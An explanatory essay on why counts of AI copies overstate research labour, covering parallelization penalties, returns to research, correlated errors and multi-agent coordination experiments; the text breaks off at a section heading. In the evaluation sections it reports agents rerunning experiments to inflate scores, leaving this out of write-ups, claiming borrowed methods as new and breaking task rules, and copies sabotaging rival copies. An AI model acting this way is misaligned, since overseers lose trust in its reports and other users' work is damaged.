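# Why a million AI copies are not a million researchers: parallelization penalties and research bottlenecks

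## How copy counts are calculated and what they leave out

A copy count is the number of instances of an AI model that a given stock of chips can run at once. Forecasters use copy counts to estimate what will happen when a model can do the work of a human researcher, especially one who improves AI. They usually multiply the number of copies by the work each copy does. If a company's chips can run a million copies and each does the work of one researcher, they conclude that the company has gained a million researchers. They measure this work in researcher-equivalents, each equal to the research labour that one human researcher supplies.

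The copy count matters most to people who expect a software intelligence explosion, meaning accelerating AI progress that comes from AI improving AI software, without more chips. Critics mostly accept that the copies could exist. They object that parallel work brings diminishing returns, that copies of one model share mistakes, and that experiments need computing power, which extra copies do not supply. The count itself rests on a short calculation with some generous assumptions.

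### From a training run to a copy count

Training a large model takes far more computation than running one copy of it, so a developer who has just finished training has enough chips to run many copies. Two rules of thumb give an estimate of how many.

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Their parameters are the internal numbers that training adjusts. To produce one token, a model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, so running it takes about 2 operations per parameter per token. Training needs the same pass through the model and then a pass backwards, which works out how each parameter should change and costs about twice as much. That makes about 6 operations per parameter per token. (Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and then only the active ones count.)

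Write P for the number of parameters, D for the number of training tokens and T for the seconds that training lasted. The cluster performed 6PD operations in time T. If it spends the same number of operations on running the model, it produces 6PD ÷ 2P = 3D tokens, three times as many as it trained on. P cancels, so the size of the model drops out. If a worker at human speed needs s tokens a second, then

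copies = 3D ÷ (T × s)

Suppose that training took 100 days and 15 trillion tokens. The cluster can then generate 45 trillion tokens in 100 days, or about 5.2 million a second. At 10 tokens a second per worker, that is about 520,000 copies. A copy can run all 168 hours of the week, while an employee works 40, so the 520,000 copies work as many hours as about 2.2 million full-time staff.

The shakiest number here is the 10 tokens a second. Nobody knows how many tokens are worth a second of a researcher's thought, and published guesses differ enormously. Situational Awareness' *From AGI to Superintelligence*, part of an essay series that the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024, put human thinking at 100 tokens a minute. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, from a research group that tracks trends in AI, took 380 words a minute, which comes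 to about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. Epoch AI then tried another yardstick, the tokens that OpenAI's model GPT-5 used on software tasks that take a person an hour, and got between 100,000 and 1 million per task. Putting each of these into the illustration gives very different workforces:

| Basis for the token rate | Tokens per second | Copies |
|---|---|---|
| Situational Awareness, human thinking | 1.7 | 3.1 million |
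| Epoch AI, human thinking | 8.3 | 625,000 |
| The illustration | 10 | 520,000 |
| Epoch AI, GPT-5 on software tasks | 28 to 280 | 19,000 to 190,000 |

The largest count is more than 160 times the smallest, on the same chips.

The formula also assumes that chips run a model as efficiently as they train it, but they are usually less efficient at running it. In training, chips can process long stretches of text at once. In generation, they must produce each token after the one before it, and memory speed often sets the limit. Epoch AI assumed that chips running models reach only 5 to 30 percent of their theoretical peak. If chips reached 40 percent in training but only 10 percent when running the model, the count would fall from 520,000 copies to 130,000. The ratio also changes over time. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6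 times while raw computing capacity grew 2.6 times, so a count that scales only with raw computing power can soon be too low.

The formula also assumes that every chip runs copies. A real developer would reserve some chips for experiments and for training the next model, as Situational Awareness acknowledged.

### What forecasters do with the number

Aschenbrenner's essay is a good example of converting a count of copies into a count of researchers. He expected fleets of tens of millions of chips by 2027, enough to run many millions of automated researchers day and night, or "perhaps 100 million human-researcher-equivalents".

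Epoch AI was more guarded in its estimate for GPT-5. It estimated a median of 19 trillion tokens a day, based on OpenAI's message traffic and the chips OpenAI used to serve its customers, which were equivalent to about 480,000 Nvidia H100s. Dividing that by human thinking speed gave 80 million digital workers, while dividing it by GPT-5's token use on software tasks gave 2.4 to 24 million. The combined median was 7 million, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. Epoch AI applied this figure only to tasks that GPT-5 could already do. An older method, which divides computing power by an estimate of the human brain's computing power, gives about 100,000 workers for OpenAI.

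By October 2026 the counts had grown with the supply of chips. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the component that limits AI chip production, from 2025 through 2027. They converted the memory into chips and multiplied by the number of agents each chip can run. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives the result as 33 to 171 million concurrent agents using frontier models, which equals the weekly hours of roughly 140 to 700 million full-time employees. With the cheaper model DeepSeek V4 Pro, the same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents. Aschenbrenner's 100 million, as a count of running sessions, falls inside the frontier-model range. But Li and Bye's figures compare only working hours and leave out how fast an agent works and how good the work is.

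A copy count can hide serial speed, which is how fast one copy thinks and works compared with a human. For the same tokens per second, the illustrative cluster could in principle run 520,000 copies at human speed or about 17,000 at thirty times human speed. (In practice, speeding up each copy tends to lower the total tokens per second, because chips work most efficiently when they serve many copies together.) Both arrangements come to 520,000 researcher-equivalents, but the faster copies could finish a long chain of reasoning, where each step depends on the last, in a thirtieth of the time the slower ones would need.

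Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) gives separate figures for the number of AI systems and their speed. The paper, from a research organisation that expects large gains from automated research, describes a hypothetical AI company that replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking at 30 times human speed. It gives a total of 30,000 expert-level AIs, which implies about 1,000 human researchers at the start. Multiplying the 30,000 AIs by their speed gives 900,000 researcher-equivalents, or 900 times the original labour.

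In Forethought's simplest model, the pace of software progress rises with the square root of research labour, since experiments matter too. The model further discounts parallel labour by the parallelization penalty λ, an exponent that the paper sets at 0.6. Having 30 times as many researchers then multiplies the pace by 30^(0.5 × 0.6), about 2.8, and making each one 30 times faster multiplies it by 30^0.5, about 5.5. Together, these turn 900 times the labour into about 15 times the pace. After weighing surveys of AI researchers and other evidence, and allowing for easy gains that weaker AI would already have taken, Forethought settled on a median of 8 and a range from 2 to 32. So a prominent case for an intelligence explosion already discounts the headline labour figure by about 99 percent, and it still gives about a 60 percent chance of more than three years of AI progress in one year.

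### Three questions in one equation

Equating a million copies with a million researchers conflates three questions: whether one copy does a researcher's whole job, whether N copies do N times the work of one, and whether N times the work yields N times the progress.

Forecasts answer these questions in different places, and not always openly. Forethought assumes that AI systems can do the whole job by defining them as "equally capable", and uses exponents for the other questions. *Counting AGIs*, an essay on the likely size of the first population of human-level AIs, compares a hundred million of them to a doubling of the US workforce, on the condition that each is as productive as a typical American worker. Most of the argument depends on that condition. Epoch AI's *The future of AI* lists a July 2026 report on whether the work adds up, which argues that limits to parallel work could delay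 a runaway even with millions of virtual researchers. The technology writer Ramez Naam is most sceptical about progress per unit of work. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he estimates that the loop by which AI improves itself would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself.

### Does one copy do a researcher's whole job?

As of late 2026, the best evidence suggests that AI cannot yet automate AI R&D, with some surprising exceptions. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye 2026, for Epoch AI) describes the most direct test, InnovationEval, which tests whether an AI agent can discover a machine learning technique as good as one that human researchers recently published. The human benchmark was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which trains a model to learn from its own earlier mistakes. Epoch AI gave two models that had never seen the SDPO paper,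 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5, 3,000 GPU-hours each and no internet access. Each had to invent a new technique for post-training (the stage that refines a model after its main training), implement it, run the experiments, and beat a strong existing baseline. Each agent's score was its method's improvement over the baseline as a share of SDPO's improvement.

Fable 5's method gave no improvement. Sol's reached 35 percent of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower, and part of the gain came from going outside the task's rules. When Epoch AI compared scores at similar training times and counted only the legitimate part, the figure fell to 15 percent. Even that gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods that Sol had access to.

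When progress stalled, both agents reran nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better number, and the transcripts show that both recognised this would inflate their results. Sol's write-up omitted the reruns, and Fable 5's mentioned them in passing. Both presented borrowed or useless mechanisms as new. A person would have to check all of this work, and copy counts don't subtract that labour.

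A lack of ideas was only part of the problem, because newer models, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper, also fell short of its result. GPT-6 Astra did best, by partly rebuilding SDPO without saying so. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method but gave up after several bad experiments. Fable 5 fell short even when given the paper's text. These tests concern a single paper by human researchers, which is a narrow basis for judging AI research in general. Owen and Bye also say that the models did far better than models from a year earlier would have.

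Other tests had similar results, though. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* gave frontier agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and thousands of dollars of computing power, and had the papers' authors grade the results. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions. In November 2026 Epoch AI tried six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on its staff's everyday tasks. According to its *Our latest work*, none met the standard it expects of an employee.

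The strongest evidence on the other side comes from *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), a benchmark that uses eight open-ended research tasks to measure what researchers call taste. The model under test designs experiments, a fixed coding agent runs them, and the model interprets the results. Compared with the best human attempt on each task, from a pool of 24 experts, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 needed 2.3 times less computing power to reach the same score, at about a thirtieth of the cost. The confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, but even the low end is above 1, which would be parity. Since December 2025, the frontier models' advantage on this measure has doubled about every three months.

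These results are more consistent than they seem. TasteVal tests only one part of the job, because the model is given a fixed problem and doesn't have to write the code, and the best model beats the experts at that part. InnovationEval tests the whole process, including coming up with an idea worth testing and reporting honestly whether it worked.

More copies also cannot fully make up for an AI that can do only part of a researcher's job. For example, if AI did 80 percent of the job instantly and people still had to do the rest, research would go at most five times faster, whether there were a thousand copies or a million.

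### Agent use and research output at OpenAI

OpenAI's data on its own staff show how far agent activity can exceed output. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on September 6, states that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. An agent-workday is eight hours of an agent's running time, and before June the agents' total was still below the humans'. The median researcher by agent use was spending more than $600 a day on agents at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the 90th percentile more than $7,000. "Researcher" in these figures means any member of the research organisation, including managers and infrastructure staff. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* describes the recent trend in that spending. *Better Call Sol The Workhorse* quotes an earlier OpenAI statement that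 its internal use of agent tokens had grown about 22-fold in six months, and that such figures do not by themselves measure research progress.

Counting each agent-workday as a researcher's workday would give OpenAI the labour of a research organisation four times its size, a conclusion OpenAI does not draw. It believes that agents are "meaningfully accelerating research progress" but expects the overall pace to lag behind these metrics, because the tasks that are hardest to automate take up more and more of people's effort. High-level planning still made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote. When agents successfully completed tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, a human had to step in at least once in more than half of them.

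Experiments are closer to output than tokens are, and OpenAI's follow-up of November 18, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, counts them as outputs and agent usage as an input. The number of experiments per active experimenter rose through 2026, and in August it reached its highest level since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025. But the company's computing power also grew significantly over that time, so some of the extra experiments may be due more to new chips than to agents.

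## Diminishing returns to researchers working in parallel

A factory that doubles its workers, machines and materials can at least double its output, because it can run the same process twice. Doubling the inputs to research doesn't guarantee twice the progress. If two teams find the same algorithm, the second discovery adds almost nothing, since everyone can already use the first. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) starts from this contrast. Extra researchers help only if they can split the work into different useful tasks, do them at the same time and combine the results.

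Some work is hard to split because each step depends on the one before. A researcher has to see how the first experiment turned out before designing the second. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) draws on two old results from computing about the limits of parallel work. Under Amdahl's law, the share of a job that must be done in sequence limits how much parallel work can speed it up. The share that only people can do limits the gain from AI in the same way. Under Brooks's law, communication overhead grows with the square of the team's size. For example, 10 people form 45 pairs, and 100 people form 4,950.

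### The parallelization penalty

Economists usually represent these losses with a single exponent, λ, called the parallelization penalty. N researchers working in parallel count as N^λ, where λ usually lies between 0 and 1 and a lower value means a harsher penalty. Nothing is lost at λ = 1, but at λ = 0.5, doubling the pace takes four times as many researchers.

Tom Davidson used this rule in a model of AI takeoff that Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, published in 2023. The model's median estimate was that AI would take three years to go from being able to perform 20 percent of tasks to being able to perform all of them. At its default λ of 0.7, a million copies count as about 15,800 researchers. Some forecasters also try λ = 0.4, which lowers that number to about 250.

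These totals are relative to one researcher working alone, and the penalty applies to human teams too. At λ = 0.4, a company's 1,000 human researchers count as only 16. Replacing them with a million equally able copies would multiply the company's research labour by 16, or by 126 at λ = 0.7. Both gains are large but far smaller than the thousandfold increase in headcount.

The evidence for these values of λ is thin, and nobody has a good measurement of it for AI research. The 0.4 figure seems to come from studies of software engineering, and forecasters treat it as about the harshest penalty proposed.

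Trent Kannegieter argued in *Review report of Davidson on takeoff speeds 2023* that a λ of 0.7 is too mild a penalty, because companies and governments chasing a lucrative technology with military uses will duplicate one another's work, and hype attracts investors who cannot tell good projects from bad. A commenter replied that secretive rivals and ill-informed investors are normal in many industries, and Kannegieter partly agreed. Lowering λ from 0.7 to 0.1, at which a million copies count as four, delayed full automation from 2040 to 2045 on Davidson's best-guess settings, and the commenter found a delay of two or three years on other settings. These results cover only when full automation arrives, but the penalty matters most afterwards, when the number of researchers jumps.

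### When progress accelerates

Even a harsh penalty does not rule out a software intelligence explosion. What matters is how λ compares with the rate at which new ideas get harder to find. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* sets out the standard equation, which the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

growth rate of A = θ × R^λ × A^(−β)

Here A is software quality, for example how much useful AI work a fixed stock of chips can do. R is research labour, and θ is a constant. β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. At β = 0.5, once software is four times as good, the same researchers improve it at half the percentage rate.

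Suppose AI does all the research and the stock of chips is fixed. If A doubles, the chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so R doubles too. Replacing R with A in the equation makes the growth rate proportional to A^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, the returns to research, r = λ/β, are above 1 and each improvement speeds up the next. At r = 1 growth is steady, and below 1 it slows down.

This step is simplest when better software reduces the compute needed to run each copy. When an improvement makes each copy more capable instead, the model needs a rule for how many ordinary researchers a more capable copy is worth. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) assumes that this number rises in proportion to the copy's capability, and calls the assumption potentially questionable.

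*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimated r for three fields of AI, with central values from 1.2 to 1.9. It compared each field's average rate of software progress with the growth in its number of published papers, a proxy for research labour. The estimate for language models was the highest, with a 90 percent interval from 1.07 to 3.21. The intervals for computer vision and reinforcement learning both include values below 1, and the wider of the two runs from 0.38 to 2.71.

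Paper counts are a poor measure of research labour, partly because they miss ideas from neighbouring fields, such as the "residual connections" commonly used in language models, which were inspired by work in computer vision. Ho and Whitfill therefore also tried OpenAI's staff numbers and computing budget. Together, these inputs grew slightly faster than software quality, which puts r at about 0.96. That estimate counts growing computing power as an input, so r would be lower still if experiments need more chips and the supply is fixed.

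Other estimates of r also fall close to the threshold of 1. Epoch AI's earlier work found 0.83 for computer chess, the field with the best data, but put the whole US economy at about 0.3. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) estimates 1.07 for AI efficiency improvements, with a 95 percent interval from 0.45 to 2.52. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) is more optimistic, concluding that feedback could overcome diminishing returns. An r above 1 is plausible, but the data do not establish it.

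The threshold r = 1 applies only once AI does all the research. Until then the feedback is weaker, because people still do part of the work. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that for progress to accelerate without more chips or people, each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general AI ability, would have to raise AI research productivity by at least 15 percent. It estimates that the actual increase has been about 9 percent per point since coding agents appeared, and is rising.

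### Why history reveals r but not λ

Suppose that software quality has grown at a steady rate while research labour has also grown steadily. In the equation, the push from extra researchers must then exactly offset the drag from harder problems:

λ × growth rate of R = β × growth rate of A

Rearranging gives r = λ/β = growth rate of A ÷ growth rate of R. We can therefore estimate the ratio from past growth rates, but many pairs of λ and β fit those rates equally well.

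If research labour grows at 30 percent a year and software quality at 40 percent, then r = 4/3. Both sides of the equation equal 12 percent when λ = 0.4 and β = 0.3, and 24 percent when λ = 0.8 and β = 0.6. Both pairs therefore fit the historical data equally well, but a million copies are equivalent to about 250 researchers under the first and about 63,000 under the second. Distinguishing between them would require a sudden change in the number of researchers, with the effect measured before problems had time to get harder.

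The problem shows up in the published fits. Chan and colleagues report that λ averages 1.40 and β averages 1.01 over Ho and Whitfill's three fields. A λ of 1.40 implies increasing returns to parallel work. Doubling the researchers would multiply progress by 2.6, and a million copies would count as about 250 million. Ho and Whitfill call such exponents unrealistic, but they hope that the ratio of λ to β can still be estimated even though the individual values cannot.

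But forecasts of speed depend on λ as well as r. Chan and colleagues use the averages to calculate how quickly progress could accelerate after full automation, starting with software quality doubling every 4.5 months. With λ − β = 0.39, each doubling takes about 76 percent as long as the one before, and the pace of progress rises tenfold in about a year and a half. If λ is 0.4 and r stays the same, β is 0.29 and each doubling takes about 93 percent as long as the one before, so the tenfold rise takes about four and a half years. Neither figure includes the jump in research labour when the copies first arrive, which also depends on λ.

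### Fewer copies at higher speed

In his reply to Kannegieter, Davidson argued that data on human researchers make the penalty look harsher than it would be for AI. One reason is that wages rise when spending on a field increases. Suppose spending rises tenfold and wages double, so the number of researchers rises only fivefold. With a true λ of 0.7, progress speeds up about 3.1 times. Someone who compared that speedup with the tenfold rise in spending would calculate a λ of 0.49.

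Average talent also tends to fall as a field grows, because the field has already hired many of the best people. That lowers the measured return to extra researchers even if they coordinate perfectly. The millionth copy of a model is as capable as the first, although it has the same blind spots. These are good reasons to doubt that a harsh penalty inferred from spending on human researchers applies to AI, but they do not show what the penalty for AI would be.

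Davidson's other argument is that a developer can avoid much of the penalty by running fewer copies faster. If chips can supply M researcher-equivalents in total, then at s times human speed they run M/s copies. Speed does not create duplicated work, so those copies count as

s × (M/s)^λ = s^(1−λ) × M^λ

Running at speed s therefore multiplies the result by s^(1−λ), so speed helps more when the parallelization penalty is harsher (lower λ). At 100 times human speed, the multiplier is about 4 when λ = 0.7 and about 16 when λ = 0.4.

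| λ | A million copies at human speed | 10,000 copies at 100 times human speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 250 | 4,000 |
| 0.6 | 4,000 | 25,000 |
| 0.7 | 15,800 | 63,000 |
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

Davidson went further and suggested that a harsh penalty would make the boost from human-level AI bigger. A harsh penalty does make speed more valuable relative to numbers, but under the N^λ rule it increases the boost only if there are fewer copies than people they replace. If 10,000 copies running at 100 times human speed replace 1,000 people, research labour rises about 500-fold at λ = 0.7 but only about 250-fold at λ = 0.4.

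A commenter on the review noticed a related problem in Davidson's original model. The model applied the exponent λ to the whole output of research, so it also discounted pure speed-ups, such as AI tools that let the same people work twice as fast. Forethought's later model fixes this by not applying λ to speed.

Hardware limits how far developers can take this trade, and faster thinking does not make an experiment finish sooner. Chan and colleagues note that large training runs can take three months or more. A copy that thinks 100 times faster than a person spends more of its time waiting for results than a person would, unless it can learn the same things from shorter runs.

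### Trammell's ceiling on parallel work

All these calculations assume that λ stays the same however many researchers there are. Philip Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, rejects that assumption in *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*, the July 2026 paper that his Epoch AI article summarises. With any fixed λ above 0, enough researchers can produce any speed of progress, even if the number needed is implausibly large. At λ = 0.4, going a thousand times faster takes about 32 million times as many researchers.

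Trammell gives the example of a factory that wants to build robots faster or more cheaply. No number of today's engineers, using today's tools, could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test possible improvements, probably over several rounds. Ho and Whitfill make the same point about AI research. Even infinitely many copies of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models, could not make unlimited progress in five minutes.

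Trammell's model therefore has a second input, which he calls parallelization technology. It includes the tools and methods that let people or AIs divide research, coordinate it and recombine the results. For example, an accurate simulator of the factory would let engineers test many changes at once. Another example is Anthropic's agent teams, in which many AI agents work on one project. The scarcer of the two inputs, research labour or parallelization technology, limits useful research effort.

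Suppose, for illustration, that today's tools can occupy at most 10,000 researchers at once. A million copies would then achieve no more than 10,000 would. At λ = 0.7, they would count as about 630 researchers, compared with 15,800 under the usual rule. An earlier formula by Trammell, which Ho and Whitfill describe, sets a more gradual limit that depends on software quality, so that extra researchers add less and less as their number grows.

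Trammell argues that a company could not get enough chips to run every possible experiment at once and keep the best result, because there are too many possibilities. Even if each parameter were a single bit, a model with 10 trillion parameters would have 2^(10 trillion) possible settings. Storing them all with today's technology would take a structure so large that light would need far longer than the age of the universe to cross it.

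In practice, he sees two limits on parallel AI research. First, experiments contain computations that must wait for earlier ones, so more chips allow more experiments at once but don't make each one shorter. Second, the researchers have to avoid repeating one another's plans, learn from one another's results and combine what they find.

Trammell thinks that parallelization technology has usually kept up in the past, and that research was limited more by a shortage of researchers. If so, we can learn little from historical data about where the ceiling on parallel research is. Automation could increase research labour much faster than before, and the outcome would then depend on how fast that ceiling rises.

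We can state his argument roughly in the earlier notation. Suppose the ceiling rises in proportion to A^φ, while the number of AI researchers rises in proportion to A. Once the ceiling is the tighter limit, the growth rate is proportional to A^(λφ−β), and progress accelerates only if φ is above 1/r, which is 0.75 for r = 4/3.

| How fast parallelization technology improves | φ, if r = 4/3 | What happens after automation |
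|---|---|---|
| At least as fast as research labour grows | 1 or more | Progress accelerates as in the usual model |
| More slowly than research labour, but faster than steady growth requires | 0.75 to 1 | Progress still accelerates, but more gradually |
| Just fast enough for steady growth | 0.75 | Growth may be faster than before, but it does not keep accelerating |

Trammell's model also predicts no explosion on a fixed stock of chips if r is below 1, but an r above 1 makes an explosion possible without guaranteeing it. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates are above 1, so they can't settle whether an explosion would occur.

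Trammell agrees that automating research will probably still produce a technological explosion, and that limits on parallel work might not even delay it. AI researchers may be much easier to coordinate than people, because new copies can start with the same knowledge and share code and experiment logs without years of training. He expects that this could bring a large one-time jump in how many can usefully work together. Automation could also speed up research without adding researchers, because each copy can become more capable. The copies also won't leave to found rival companies, as human researchers do. But he objects to assuming that an unlimited number of researchers can usefully work together, and to forecasting the timing of an explosion without knowing how fast that limit rises.

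### A test of parallel research

Trammell proposes measuring the ceiling by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem for the same length of time. He suggests the problem of making NanoGPT, a small language model, cheaper to train. Researchers already compete on a version of this problem in the NanoGPT speedrun, which *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* describes as a contest to train a GPT-2 model in the shortest time.

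The experiment would show the point at which extra agents mostly repeat one another's work or get in one another's way. Repeating it with better coordination tools would show how far those tools raise that point. The experiment would also provide the sudden change in research labour that historical data lack. Every group would start from the same software, so differences between groups would reflect parallel work more than the growing difficulty of the problem. Each group would still need enough chips for its experiments, because a shortage of computing power could look like a parallelization penalty.

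Trammell's paper also suggests studying past speedrun records to see whether the improvements work independently or work well only in combination. Many teams could have found independent improvements at the same time, but researchers probably had to find the others in order. Either study would cover one small model with a clear score, and the answer could differ for frontier research, where researchers also have to decide which problem to work on.

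## Correlated errors and coordination among copies of one model

Human researchers have different training, habits and interests, so even a badly organised group will try a variety of ideas. Copies of one model have the same weights. If those weights lead one copy to favour a certain experiment or overlook a certain bug, the other copies will tend to do the same. Because of these correlated errors, which related models also tend to share, agreement among the models is weak evidence that they are right.

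Copies of a model behave differently because models usually pick each token partly at random, and because the copies can have different contexts, meaning the instructions, documents and earlier work they are working from. But the randomness only varies the choice among ideas that the weights already make likely. If a model cannot recognise some kind of flaw, a second copy that reviews the work will probably miss it too.

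Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) gives several examples of agents making the same choices. When 30 agents running on the same model started a programming project at the same time, 18 of them chose the name "mvp-game-loop" for their branch, a separate line of work on the shared code. In a writing exercise with no set subject, multiple agents in multiple runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". Another group had instructions to work together while each agent created something impressive. Over half of these agents built either a ray tracer, which draws images by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile its own code. Although the agents could talk to one another, those with similar projects ran into similar failures.

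Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more than this, because they will have different contexts and won't all run on its Claude models. It still expects them to act much more alike than people would in the same situation.

### What agreement among copies is worth

Suppose that N copies each estimate the same quantity, such as how much a proposed change would speed up training. All the estimates are equally accurate on average, and the errors of any two have correlation c, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Write v for the variance of one copy's error, a measure of how widely it scatters. The average of the N estimates then has an error variance of

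v × (1 + (N − 1)c) ÷ N

The average of n independent estimates would have a variance of v ÷ n. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judgments that the N copies are worth:

n = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)c)

As N grows, n approaches a limit of 1/c, because averaging cancels the part of the error that differs from copy to copy but not the part that all copies share.

| Copies judging one question | Worth at c = 0.01 | Worth at c = 0.1 | Worth at c = 0.5 |
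|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 | 2.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 10 | 2.0 |

At a weak correlation of c = 0.1, a million copies are worth about ten independent judges, and the first hundred copies provide nearly all of that. The parallelization penalty λ is milder in this respect because, under N^λ, extra researchers always add something.

The formula applies only when many copies judge one question. A million copies that each test a different program still carry out a million tests, although they may all overlook the same kind of bug. The formula also doesn't apply to a search in which answers can be checked reliably, because one success is enough. Correlation still lowers the chance of that success. When each of 100 copies has a 1 percent chance of finding a proof, the group's chance is 63 percent if the attempts are independent, but only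 1 percent if all the copies follow the same line of thought.

Anthropic's examples show that copies have similar ideas, but don't give a value for c. To measure it, researchers would need to ask many copies the same questions and compare their answers with the correct ones. The value would probably vary with the kind of question.

### Sharing evidence

A group of copies can do better than an average of separate guesses if its members tell one another what they have found. Anthropic tested this with a "hidden profile" task, which psychologists have long used on human groups. Four agents had to choose between two options in a scenario such as hiring, investing or buying property. The facts known to all four favoured the wrong option. Other facts, each known to only one agent, decisively favoured the right one. The agents discussed the choice and then voted. Anthropic ran the task 400 times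 for each model.

Most models' groups chose correctly in only 17 to 36 percent of runs, while a coin toss would have been right half the time. One agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so the evidence was sufficient and the groups failed to combine it. The exception was Anthropic's Mythos 5, whose groups chose correctly in about 85 percent of runs.

Anthropic designed the task so that the shared evidence would mislead, so these figures don't measure how often groups of AI researchers would go wrong. Human groups also fail this way, so the result is no reason to think that copies coordinate worse than people. But it is evidence against the idea that copies of one model automatically pool what they know. Copies have the same background knowledge because they share weights, but each must still pass on what it learned from its own experiments, and the others must take that evidence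 seriously enough.

Telling agents to trust a lone dissenter more would help with hidden evidence but hurt when one of the sources is faulty. In another Anthropic experiment, an agent relied on reports from four others, one of which sometimes lied, and it made worse decisions when it believed all of them. Newer models were better at noticing the contradictions.

Combining answers from different models has a similar difficulty. In an earlier test described in *Why one AI is better than four*, Azhar and Warren (2026) blended several models' answers, and the blend kept only about a quarter of the good ideas that had come from a single model. A varied group of models helps little if the method of combining their work discards the unusual ideas.

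### Dividing the work

When the parts of a job are nearly independent, groups of agents already do well. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. Using the model Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws with 27 million tokens, while agents working separately found 21 with 6.5 million. But the separate agents were told to search only each project's core code, and about half of the group's flaws were outside it. Within the core code, the two methods found a similar number of flaws per token. Each method found flaws that the other missed, and only 12 turned up in both searches.

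Coordination got much harder when agents depended on one another's work. Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents build a text-based fantasy game over 12 hours. As the groups grew, a smaller share of the agents' proposed code changes made it into the finished program. The share fell steeply for the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 proposals and Opus 4.6 opened 980, but they completed few of them, often because the changes conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided most conflicts by rarely editing one another's files. Only Sonnet 5 both shared code and got most of its changes accepted. Assigning roles or appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference, and all the games were bad.

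Conflicting instructions can also set copies against each other, even though they may have no careers or rival companies to pursue. Anthropic told three copies of the same model to rewrite one program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about the others. All the models tested began to sabotage their rivals, for example by disabling accounts or running scripts that repeatedly killed competing processes. With Mythos 5, 98 percent of runs ended in a truce, but most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled.

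The improvement in newer models supports the view that coordination problems will fade. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicted that developers would train models to cooperate rather than keep relying on elaborate prompts to organise them. Ethan Mollick, a management professor, had expected that people would have to design the structure of agent groups, at least for a while. In *The Dot and the Swarm* (2026), he says he was wrong and that AI can also learn to organise work.

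### What extra agents cost and add

Coordination uses computing power even when it succeeds. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* reports that groups of agents typically use 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent for equivalent tasks. Each agent needs its own copy of the background material, and the agents must exchange messages and summarise their work for the next agent. If a group used five times the tokens for the same result, a developer whose chips were already fully used could finish only a fifth as many tasks as it could with single agents.

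Whether extra agents help depends on the task. Google Research's *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* found that agents with a central coordinator did 81 percent better than one agent at financial analysis, where different agents can study revenue, costs and competitors at the same time. On PlanCraft, a planning test in which each step depends on the last, using several agents lowered performance by as much as 70 percent. According to the news site The Decoder, the same research found that adding agents helped little or not at all once a single agent could succeed about 45 percent of the time. Errors compounded up to 17 times faster than with one agent when the agents didn't share information, and about 4 times faster when they had a coordinator.

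A group of AI agents may outperform a single agent only because it used more computing power. The Decoder's *New Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute* reports that extra computing power explains much of the apparent advantage of groups, with some important exceptions. A fair test must therefore let the single agent use as many tokens as the group.

The philosopher Toby Ord has estimated λ for agents on roughly this basis (described in Clark 2026, *Import AI 475*). Four agents needed about twice as many tokens in total as one agent to reach the same performance. Each therefore used half as many as the single agent, so working in parallel they could in theory finish in half the time. More generally, Ord found that ten times as many agents achieve as much as one agent given 3 to 5 times as many tokens. That puts λ between about 0.5 and 0.7, close to the values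 forecasters already use. Ord had hoped for a lower λ, which would have made an intelligence explosion less likely.

The pattern may not hold for a million agents, though, and Trammell's ceiling could stop it sooner.

### Naam's case that agents add speed more than ability

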